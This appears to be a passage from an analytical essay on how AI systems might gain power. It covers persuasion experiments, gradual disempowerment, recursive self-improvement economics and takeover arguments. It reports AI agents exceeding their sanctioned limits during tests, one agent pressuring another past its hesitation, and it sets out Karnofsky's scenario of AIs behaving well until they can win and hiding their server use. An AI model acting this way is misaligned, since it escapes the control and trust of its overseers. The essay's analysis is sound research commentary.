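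Such behaviour was also rare. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic found six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The firm adds that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern.

That rate is less reassuring for a company that runs millions of agents, since a million similar runs would produce about 43 such cases. This is only a rough estimate, because the six runs fell into three clusters. The limits also may not have done much to keep the damage small. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the intrusion until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public, so the harm seems to have stayed small mainly because the agents were after test answers. Newer models do not clearly behave better, either. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than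 the company's earlier models.

An AI system can therefore have power that nobody chose to grant it. It is still true that people supply the tools and the opportunity, but the agent then goes further than they intended. None of these cases came close to a catastrophe.

The ability to copy itself would matter more than most things an AI agent could take, because it would let a model keep running after its developer switched off the original. Models' success rates on AISI's tests of this ability rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. But AISI considered models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggle to obtain and keep new computing resources, and it had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves.

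AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes these tests as simplified. The main simplification is that they test each part of replication separately. A model that fails at a necessary part probably can't replicate, but AISI explains that a model that passes every part might still fail at the whole. If replication took five steps and a model had an independent 60 per cent chance of completing each, it would complete all five about 8 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent a step, it would complete all five about 59 per cent of the time, so improvement on individual steps can make progress on the whole task look sudden.

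### Persuasion

An agent that can't break through a limit may be able to persuade someone to remove it. Bostrom worried that an isolated machine with only a text interface could do this. Power gained by persuasion is an awkward case for the argument that an AI can gain power nobody decided to grant, since a person did formally decide to grant it.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest, because they think persuasion involves a lot of unavoidable error and people are already close to the limit of what is possible. If they are right, keeping control of AI becomes much easier.

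The best recent evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, argued about it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI model. A comparison group chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

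The best human persuaders could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and got about eight hours of paid preparation. Some later returned for another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
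| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI seems to have won by writing more, and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

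In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Neither result tests what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and they often give to charity without being pressed, whereas an employee who hands over a credential may lose her job. Narayanan and Kapoor had made the same objection to an earlier test, in which people could give up a £20 bonus, and a £1 bonus is an even smaller sacrifice.

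The results weaken the reason behind the prediction, though. If people were close to the limit of persuasion, an AI could not have been 50% more persuasive than world champions. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did clearly better than the AI. Self-interest may create a separate barrier that no argument can overcome, but that claim would need its own evidence.

Even if the prediction is correct, an AI system may still be able to gain power this way. An agent can seek wider permissions without asking anyone to act against their own interest. The engineers at the electricity company extended their agent's permissions because doing so saved them an hour, and an agent that could make that case persuasively in 294 words might get the permissions sooner.

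The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. This fading matters a lot for elections but less for permissions, because a person needs to be persuaded only long enough to click "allow". The experiments also involved strangers who talked by text for a few minutes. Staff who work with an agent talk to it every day, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

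Throughout, the AI argued for what the researchers had told it to. The people who own or hire such systems will probably be the first to gain power from them.

### How advice turns into control

An AI system can gain power without taking or asking for anything if people follow its advice. In the last route on Sotala's list, people may lack the time, motivation or confidence to check what a confined system recommends, especially once it has a good record. Acting on its recommendations becomes normal practice, then challenging them becomes difficult, and eventually the AI more or less dictates the decisions.

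Each step can be sensible. Suppose the electricity company buys a system that recommends which lines to switch off in a storm but has no permissions on the grid. In the first year, an engineer works out every case herself and compares her answer with the system's. Over 1,000 decisions, the system is right 980 times and she is right 950 times. If each choice has only two options and their mistakes are independent, they disagree 68 times, and the system is right in 49 of those.

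The company makes the system's recommendation the default. The engineer may still overrule it, but she has to write down why. When she does overrule it, she is usually wrong and her managers blame her, but nobody blames her for following a bad recommendation. So she overrules it less and less. After a few years the company stops teaching new engineers to do the calculation, since they would hardly ever use it. By then the system is effectively making the decision, even though an engineer still presses the button to carry it out.

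Nobody in this example was careless, since deferring to the system reduced mistakes from 50 in 1,000 to 20. The engineer's own calculation would have been right in 19 of those 20 cases, but she could not have told them apart from the 49 cases where she was wrong and the system was right. The company gave up her calculation to save her time. If the system later developed a fault, or if someone tampered with it, nobody would be able to notice from the recommendations alone.

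Sotala gives a real example from the army, where some robots detect snipers and point them out to soldiers. Once the soldiers trust the robot, one could say that they are carrying out its orders, and giving it a gun would only remove the formality of a human pulling the trigger. Attention can fade much faster, as it did among testers within a single session in Anthropic's study of approvals.

As long as the company exists, it can formally take back control at any time, since the system has no way to stop it. Whether it can do so in practice depends on whether anyone still knows how to do the work, and on whether the company could survive the extra cost while its competitors kept following their own systems' advice.

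### When a whole society does it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the same process on the scale of a civilisation. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but perhaps more because none of these systems can run without people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Firms need workers, whose wages make them customers that firms have to please. Governments need taxpayers and officials, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey.

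If AI systems do the work, each of these dependencies weakens. Firms that insist on close human supervision lose business to firms that do not. States funded by taxes on AI companies have less reason to keep their citizens educated or content, and an automated police force will not refuse an order to fire on a crowd. All of this could happen without any AI system plotting it, even if every system did exactly what its user asked.

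The remedies can make the problem worse. Suppose the government taxes the AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can then afford food, but they rely on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden". In their milder scenario, people grow richer while their share of decisions falls towards zero. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

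The paper's best evidence comes from states funded by oil. Their governments need less tax from citizens, who tend to have less say. This supports the link between being needed and having influence. But oil states are still ruled by people. The comparison suggests that most of humanity could lose its influence to a few owners and officials, which would be terrible, but it does not show that those few would also lose control to the machines. That would happen only if the owners deferred to their systems, as the engineer did. Kulveit and colleagues consider both outcomes possible.

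The rest is a forecast. Labour's share of American income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, through electrification and computers. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move on to others, but AI may eventually do almost all mental work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalls while people are still better at many jobs, much of the dependence on people remains.

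Kulveit and colleagues cite Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, for the claim that close supervision would fail because AI systems will work too fast and on too large a scale. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a world that gets steadily better at achieving what it can measure. A police force that uses AI to lower the number of reported crimes may end up with fewer reports but just as much crime. As more of society runs this way, the figures keep improving while people lose the ability to tell whether their lives are improving, and the ability to change course.

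Christiano also described a more violent ending. Training might produce some systems that seek influence, and such a system would have good reason to behave well as long as that earned it more responsibility. Then a war or a natural disaster disrupts the normal checks, and many of these systems fail or turn on people at about the same time. The power they already have helps them take more, since an agent that already runs the electrical grid, for example, does not need to break into it.

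### What corporations show

Grace tests arguments like these by replacing the word "AI" with "corporation". Large companies pursue goals that do not match what is good for humanity, can do things far beyond any individual, and seek power. By the same reasoning, they would have taken control of the future from people some time ago. They do cause real problems, but most people would say that governments and other organisations keep them more or less in check.

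She expects the reply that corporations are different because they consist of people, or because they are not clever or coherent enough. If so, she says, people who make the argument about AI should state these differences and show that they matter.

The most important difference between corporations and AI agents seems to be that corporations consist of people. A company that wants to do something monstrous needs employees to carry it out, and some of them will refuse, resign or go to a newspaper. Agents offer less of this protection. During the July intrusion, one of OpenAI's agents noted that it should not harm real systems outside its task, and it paused. Another agent then gave it a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. OpenAI concluded that its agents did not consistently distrust goals received from one another. Copies of one model also tend to share blind spots, while a company's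 employees differ in what they are willing to do.

AI systems can also gain power through a rapid increase in their numbers. A deployer with enough computers can double its number of agents in a day, whereas a company that grows by hiring and training people takes years, which gives regulators time to respond.

Other differences support Grace's position. A corporation can own property, sign contracts, sue its critics and outlive its founders. An AI system today can do none of this in its own name, and its developer can switch it off. On legal standing alone, corporations look more dangerous than AI systems.

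Their record is also worse than the comparison suggests. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes, as Kulveit and colleagues point out. Cigarettes have killed tens of millions of people, though the industry never came close to ending human control. Grace's comparison is decent evidence that power-seeking organisations do not automatically take over the world, but poor evidence that they cannot cause mass death.

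The comparison with corporations is reassuring because corporations need people, but it will also grow weaker as companies hand their work to AI agents and need fewer people each year. Kulveit and colleagues would like governments to track, among other measures, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make. While that fraction is small, Grace can fairly cite corporations as powerful things that people have managed to live with. If it became large, the corporations would themselves be AI systems for most purposes, and their past behaviour would be little help in predicting what they would do next.

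## How a self-improvement loop would work

AI research differs from the other jobs companies give AI agents because it produces better agents. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better machine, and Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

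A self-improvement loop might not lead to an intelligence explosion. The second machine is better than the first, but its job is harder because the first has already found the easiest improvements. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the explosion may never come if ideas get harder to find too quickly, or if the research runs short of something other than intelligence.

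### One turn of the loop

Suppose an AI company owns enough chips to run 1,000 AI researchers. The AIs propose changes to how the company trains its models, write the code, run the experiments and study the results. Eventually they find changes that halve the computing power a model needs to do the same work. The company can now run 2,000 AI researchers on the same chips.

If the 2,000 find the next halving in less time than the 1,000 needed for the last one, and the pattern holds, the loop speeds up. If the remaining ideas are so hard to find that the 2,000 take longer, the loop slows down, even though AI does all the work and every generation is better than the last.

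The company could also use the savings to train a more intelligent model. Most economists leave this possibility out of their analyses because efficiency is much easier to measure than intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) therefore treats their results as something of a lower bound on what could happen.

The phrase "self-improvement" suggests an AI system that rewrites itself, as Bostrom's hypothetical superintelligence does with its source code. Agents can already do a little of this. For example, an agent can take just seconds to redesign its scaffold, the ordinary software that gives a model instructions and tools. But Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model inside the scaffold stays the same. Larger gains come from building a successor, which can take months and many chips.

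The claim that someone has to grant an AI the ability to improve itself is mostly right about the more important version of the loop, in which agents build a successor. They need the developer's chips, data and money to do that, so the developer normally has to take part. But a loop may start without the developer ever deciding to start one, because it can hand over the research in small steps, as the electricity company did with its grid. The claim is less accurate for an agent that edits its own files, which it may be able to do because somebody forgot to remove a permission.

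### Exponential growth is not an explosion

An explosion differs from exponential growth in that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Savings that earn 7 per cent a year grow exponentially, so they keep doubling about every ten years.

AI progress was already exponential when people did nearly all the research. Since 2019, according to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms have cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700, which means efficiency doubled about every nine months on average. A chart of this progress would be equally steep with or without a self-improvement loop, as long as the doubling time stayed the same.

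*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) uses "intelligence explosion" to mean ordinary exponential growth. Benthall starts from a model of Bostrom's in which the speed of improvement equals the effort put into it divided by the difficulty of improving further. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, with a doubling time that stays constant. Benthall calls this the explosion that gives Bostrom's argument its momentum.

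The choice of measure can cause the same confusion. Ord's example is chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard chess rating. Each fixed gain in Elo multiplies a program's odds of beating a given opponent by the same factor, so the same progress is exponential when measured by those odds. Efficiency is a safer measure because computing power has natural units.

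### The standard model

Many recent models of the loop adapt one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation in general. Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software and *R* the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of *S* = *c* × *R*^λ × *S*^(−β)

The constant *c* sets the overall speed. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. It is usually at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

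If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, *R* grows in step with *S*, as it did when 1,000 AI researchers became 2,000. Replacing *R* with *S* gives

growth rate of *S* = *c* × *S*^(λ−β)

The growth rate now rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. The ratio of the two, *r* = λ/β, is called the returns to research. When growth is steady, *r* is also the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles, so economists can try to estimate it from past data. (Ord uses the letter *r* for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, but the loop speeds up when either one is above 1.)

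Suppose β = 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

| Doubling | Months at *r* = 0.7 | Months at *r* = 1 | Months at *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 14.8 | 12 | 10.4 |
| Third | 18.2 | 12 | 9.1 |
| Fourth | 22.4 | 12 | 7.9 |
| Fifth | 27.6 | 12 | 6.9 |
| Sixth | 33.9 | 12 | 6.0 |
| All six | 129 (10.7 years) | 72 (6 years) | 52 (4.4 years) |

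At *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, infinitely many doublings take a finite time, 12/(1 − 0.8706), or about 93 months (7.7 years). The first seventeen doublings, which make the software 131,000 times as efficient, take about seven years. In the model, infinitely many more follow in the remaining nine months or so.

The gap between the two loops is smaller early in the table. After three doublings, the accelerating loop is less than five months ahead of the steady one, which would be easy to miss in noisy data.

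Only *r* determines whether the loop speeds up, but β also affects how sharply. Setting β = 1 keeps the arithmetic simple, though it requires λ = 1.2, which is above the usual maximum. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, *r* is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last and the series of doublings lasts about 15 years.

### Why the doublings would stop shrinking

This model can describe part of the process well and then fail near some limit, so using it doesn't require believing that software can become infinitely efficient.

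One such limit is how good the software can get. A given chip can do only so many calculations a second, and even an ideal program needs some minimum number of them. Ord lists several other possible limits, including the best a neural network can do and how much can be learned from the available training data. A loop could stall at any of these, perhaps far below the limits of intelligence itself.

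The time each loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time, also limits progress. In the equations above, software improves continuously, but a real developer has to train and test one model before that model can help with the next. Ord proves that progress in separate steps like these can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time falls towards zero fast enough. Otherwise, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite time, so total progress stays finite even if each generation brings a larger finite gain.

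Suppose that in the *r* = 1.2 example each generation doubles efficiency and takes at least three months. The doubling time falls to three months after about 5.8 years, when the software is roughly 1,000 times as efficient as at the start. Growth is then exponential again, at four doublings a year instead of the initial one, until efficiency approaches a ceiling. Ord thinks this general pattern is quite plausible, with slow exponential growth followed by a period of acceleration, faster exponential growth, and a plateau.

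### Estimates of r

Economists can estimate *r* for a period of steady growth by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues start from an estimate that efficiency triples every year. They assume that research effort has also tripled every year, because the leading developers' staff grew two- to threefold annually and the world's supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. This gives *r* = ln 3/ln 3 = 1, the boundary between speeding up and slowing down.

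That result is much less precise than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues also list other estimates of software progress, which imply very different values of *r* under the same assumption that research effort triples every year. The table below refers to pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied *r* |
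|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pretraining in general | 3 times | 1.0 |
| The whole development process, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| The whole development process, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

If λ is 1, its usual maximum, and the first doubling takes 12 months, the entire series of doublings would take a little over three years at *r* = 2.1, the top of this range. At *r* = 0.4, the bottom of the range, each doubling would take nearly three times as long as the last.

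Cunningham and colleagues cite Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) among studies that find that better software has not, by itself, made further improvement accelerate. In the model, this means β is above zero. That doesn't rule out an explosion, because the studies describe progress without AI adding to the research effort.

Davidson and Thomas Houlden then tried to forecast the size and speed of an explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where AI researchers often debate such work, objected that about half the inputs to one of the paper's estimates were guesses by five employees of AI companies. The commenter also saw no justification for the paper's estimate of λ, which measures how much researchers get in each other's way. The commenter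 accepted that crude estimates can be useful when nothing better exists. But a formal model can make them look more reliable than they are.

Better data would narrow the range, but Ord argues that returns measured over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the returns may change later. He would count a value above 1 as some evidence of an explosion, but would also want to know whether the returns are rising and how far developers can shorten the generation time. He suggests that governments might require the leading developers to report the value.

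### What could hold the loop back

Past estimates of *r* come from years when developers hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time. If AI took over the research, the supply of researchers could grow much faster than the supply of chips, and then chips might become the bottleneck.

AI research uses a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on the final training of models for release, and the rest went on experiments. A thousand new researchers without chips to run experiments on would mostly have to wait.

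How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. Researchers with more time to think might choose better experiments and need fewer of them, or it might be impossible to tell which ideas work without trying them at full scale. Economists call two inputs substitutes if one can easily replace the other, and complements if each needs the other.

In this invented example, labour and computing power start out equally important, and only labour increases. In the first column, research effort is the square root of the product of labour and computing power. In the second, it is their harmonic mean, which makes the two stronger complements.

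| AI researchers | Research effort if labour can partly replace computing power | Research effort if it mostly can't |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 31.6 | 2.0 |

In the second column, research effort can at most double, however many researchers the company runs, so the loop would soon stop speeding up. Even in the more favourable first column, research effort grows only as the square root of software efficiency, so *r* would have to be above 2 for the loop to accelerate.

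Nobody knows which column is closer to the truth. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out by studying how developers' spending responded to the relative prices of labour and computing power, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which a developer gives its teams random amounts of labour and computing power. It would be cheaper to ask the developer's research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

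More efficient software would also relax the limit somewhat, because the same chips could run more experiments. That helps less if small experiments are a poor guide to large models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that past advances in algorithms helped large models much more than small ones. If that continues, an AI researcher's excellent idea may do little good until the company has more chips.

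Some experiments also take time no matter how many researchers are waiting for them. If a training run lasts two months, a million AI researchers still have to wait two months for the final result.

The parts of research that AI cannot do yet would also limit the loop's speed. Suppose people must still do 10 per cent of the work, perhaps because AI systems have poor judgment about which questions are worth asking. Even if AI did the other 90 per cent instantly, research would go only ten times as fast. A similar limit can apply within the software. If two necessary steps in training cost the same and AI makes one of them free, the total cost only halves. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven progress to produce "growth spurts", in which the loop speeds up for a while and then stalls on tasks that are hard for AI.

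Data may be another obstacle. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most progress usually credited to algorithms comes from better data. If he is right, progress may slow because developers can filter their existing text only so many times. But AI may be able to help build new training exercises.

A loop could also make AI improve quickly at some kinds of work and not others. Progress is easiest where a computer can check the answer, as it can in programming and much of mathematics. Better AI research might therefore yield systems that are very good at optimising code but not much better than before at running a company or persuading an official. Such a loop would transform the AI industry before it had much effect elsewhere, though Cunningham and colleagues think gains in narrow skills could spill over into broader ones.

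Money could loosen several of these constraints. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, data and researchers. Cunningham and colleagues add this as a second loop to their model and show that the two loops together can cause acceleration when neither would alone. But the second loop works more slowly, because an AI company has to find customers and wait for manufacturers to build the chips.

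### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the loop's current strength, while people still do part of the research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many tests. In past data, a model's score rose by one point for roughly every 15 per cent gain in software efficiency. If *r* = 1, a one-point gain takes about 15 per cent more research effort. So the loop can sustain its acceleration only if each new point makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

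Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 per cent a point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. In 2025 it wasn't clear that AI made engineers faster at all, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded.

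The true figure could well be lower. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, put the gain at between 1.4 and 2 times. A twofold gain would be only 4.4 per cent a point. Research also speeds up less than the engineers do, because it needs computing power too. The calculation is also slightly mismatched, because Anthropic's staff were describing Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

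The loop may also be closer to the threshold than these numbers indicate, for two reasons. First, the 9 per cent is an average over more than a year. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the recent gain would be about 19 per cent a point, which is above the threshold. Second, the threshold depends on *r*. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year and *r* is about 2.1, each point needs to add only 7 or 8 per cent, so even the 9 per cent average would be enough.

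So it is reasonable to conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, but the margin is small compared with the errors. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. They cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. They also cite an Anthropic comparison of people's and AI's choices about what to do next in a research project. Mythos Preview's choices were better than people's 64 per cent of the time, up from about half the time for the 2025 models.

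Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress as a result of AI. The same month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. Both can be true because a self-improvement loop can speed up research for years without being strong enough to keep accelerating on its own.

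Anthropic's finding is still some evidence against its staff's fourfold estimate. At 9 per cent a point and *r* = 1, the loop has about 56 per cent of the strength it needs to sustain itself. In the model, feedback that strong would eventually make software progress about 2.3 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, since 1/(1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3. If no such speed-up has appeared, either the staff's estimate is too high or the effect has not had time to build up.

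Forecasters have disagreed too, partly because they were answering different questions. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips and software, would triple its pace by 2029. Superforecasters, who have unusually good prediction records, gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast could come true without progress speeding up, because an AI that can build its successor without help could still take longer to build each new one.

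### Limits outside the system

Even a strong loop would not answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that better design can't remove the outside limits on an AI system's power. Benthall makes a similar case about capability. He considers a system that predicts events from data, and lists four ways it could get better:

- It could calculate more accurately, but no calculation can be better than perfect.
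- It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start from better assumptions, but it has no intelligent way to choose them without learning from data.
- It could gather better data, but for that it has to deal with the outside world.

So a system working only on itself would eventually need faster hardware and better data. Benthall shows that if each improvement became harder to get in proportion to the system's intelligence, that intelligence would end up growing at a constant speed rather than exploding.

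These ceilings exist, but Benthall doesn't estimate how far below them AI systems are. The 700-fold gain since 2019 suggests that they were far below the ceilings then, and they may still be. He also describes a system that has only itself to work on, whereas an AI that builds successors inside a company can use the company's experiments to find better assumptions.

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that people can remove the system's outside limits for it. Developers buy chips, pay for data and give their agents more permissions because better models earn more money. AI can help with much of this work, including the design of better chips. A more capable agent is also better at finding a password or persuading someone to grant access, so improving its design can weaken the outside limits even when nobody intends to lift them.

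Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that most of this takes time and cooperation. Ord thinks it could take decades to design a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. People can also refuse to cooperate. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition got at least 20 US data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026. A developer that needs one of those data centres to train its next model has to look for another site, however good its software has become.

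## Whether catastrophe needs self-improvement

A cancelled data centre may slow a self-improvement loop, but AI systems will still improve through ordinary progress, as people design better models and find other places to put their chips. The argument from power treats an accelerating loop as one of only two ways an AI system could cause a catastrophe. If ordinary progress can also lead to a catastrophe, the possibility that the loop will stall offers little reassurance.

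### Very many ordinary workers

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems no smarter than people could overpower humanity if there were enough of them. He assumes that the systems would cooperate to do this and leaves why they would to other essays.

Karnofsky's estimate of how many copies could run starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. A developer that has just finished training therefore has enough chips to run a huge number of copies. He adapts his figures from a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, assuming that training the first human-level model takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations a second.

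10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 317 million years of running time

If training the AI took a year, the same chips could then run about 317 million copies of it at once. Karnofsky rounds this to several hundred million copies running for a year each. That is over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google and roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

He assumes that a model able to do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer arrives around 2036. He also assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. With her estimate, the same chips would run only 32 million copies. He notes that using her central estimates throughout would increase his total, because training would also take more computing power, but the model would then arrive later.

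In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei gives a more recent figure that looks much lower. He writes that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, which matches the size of computing clusters projected for about 2027. But each copy would work at 10 to 100 times human speed, so even one million could do the thinking of 10 to 100 million people, except where they had to wait for slower software or the physical world.

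The danger from many copies of an AI depends on more than their number. In her AI Impacts essay, Grace argues that it depends on how much of their labour goes into seizing power, and that this is an open empirical question. All AI systems together probably couldn't take over the world if they were only slightly more capable than John von Neumann, but they probably could if they were as capable as a million present-day civilisations.

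Even a very large AI workforce might spend little of its labour on seizing power. Suppose that 300 million copies of an AI exist and a tenth of them work as agents on long tasks. If 1 per cent of those agents have aims of their own and can secretly spend a tenth of their effort on gaining power, they do the work of 30,000 people, less than a third of the workforce of the Manhattan Project. The 1 per cent is the least realistic of these invented numbers. Copies of one model tend to share whatever aims it has, so the share is more likely to be close to zero or 100 per cent. At 100 per cent, the agents would do the work of three million people.

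Grace thinks that AI systems might at first do only a tiny fraction of the world's thinking, which would give people time to learn how to deal with attempts to gain power. Karnofsky calculates that a developer could run hundreds of millions of copies of a system as soon as it finished training the first, which is a reason to doubt that this period would last long. But the developer might not have enough useful work for the copies, or enough customers to pay for their electricity.

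Karnofsky also answers the objection that people could just unplug the servers. He agrees that this would make things harder for the AI systems, but they could behave well until they had a real chance of winning, as rebels usually do before a civil war. In the meantime, they could recruit people to rent servers for them, or make a company's servers appear busy with the company's work. He also doesn't expect AI systems owned by rival companies to keep each other in check, because that would fail if the systems cooperated. He assumes from the start that they would, but the evidence for this is thin. OpenAI's agents did cooperate in July, but they were all taking part in one company's tests.

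The argument from numbers is compatible with the claim that AI systems get their power from people. Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of multiplying AI systems and connecting them to the economy, because it's profitable. But the AI systems would still accumulate power, as companies each decided to run a few thousand more copies and together created a workforce of 300 million that nobody had planned.

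### One dangerous skill

A model that was good at one dangerous thing could also contribute to a catastrophe, even if it didn't run as many copies and wasn't especially capable in general. The usual example is help with biological weapons. A contagious disease spreads by itself, so the person who releases it doesn't need an army or much influence over society.

Anthropic assessed this danger in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the models' abilities and risks. The company concluded that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning it could substantially help groups that already have money and equipment. But Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

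The best evidence about beginners comes from a randomised trial, Hong and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Leading models had already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Such tests can't show whether a beginner could follow a model's advice in a laboratory, and earlier hands-on studies were short or had at most ten participants.

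Between June and August 2025, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that together resembled producing a virus from genetic material. They randomly assigned some participants to use AI models and others to use only the internet, and they registered their analysis plan in advance.

| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the whole sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |
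| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The first row compares about four people with about five, a difference that could easily be chance. The group with AI models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have slightly hindered people or helped them a great deal.

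The trial is fairly good evidence that AI models in mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence that they made no difference, because so few people finished the sequence that the trial could have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The models are more than a year old. The trial doesn't conflict with Anthropic's assessment, which was about groups that already have resources.

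In this kind of catastrophe, the AI system may need no permissions. It answers questions, and a person supplies the money, the laboratory and the intention to do harm. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that human misuse can cause severe harm through systems with little autonomy. An ordinary deployer's caution may therefore be irrelevant. For example, an electricity company's restrictions on its own agent don't affect what a stranger learns from another copy of the same model.

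The developer's caution still matters, because the developer can train the model to refuse such requests and can block the ones that get through. These measures fail if someone obtains the model and runs it without them.

A defender could reasonably blame the person rather than the AI system for a catastrophe of this kind, but that doesn't make the catastrophe less likely. A better defence is that making a dangerous pathogen is much harder than getting good advice about it. The trial supports this, at least for beginners using 2025 models.

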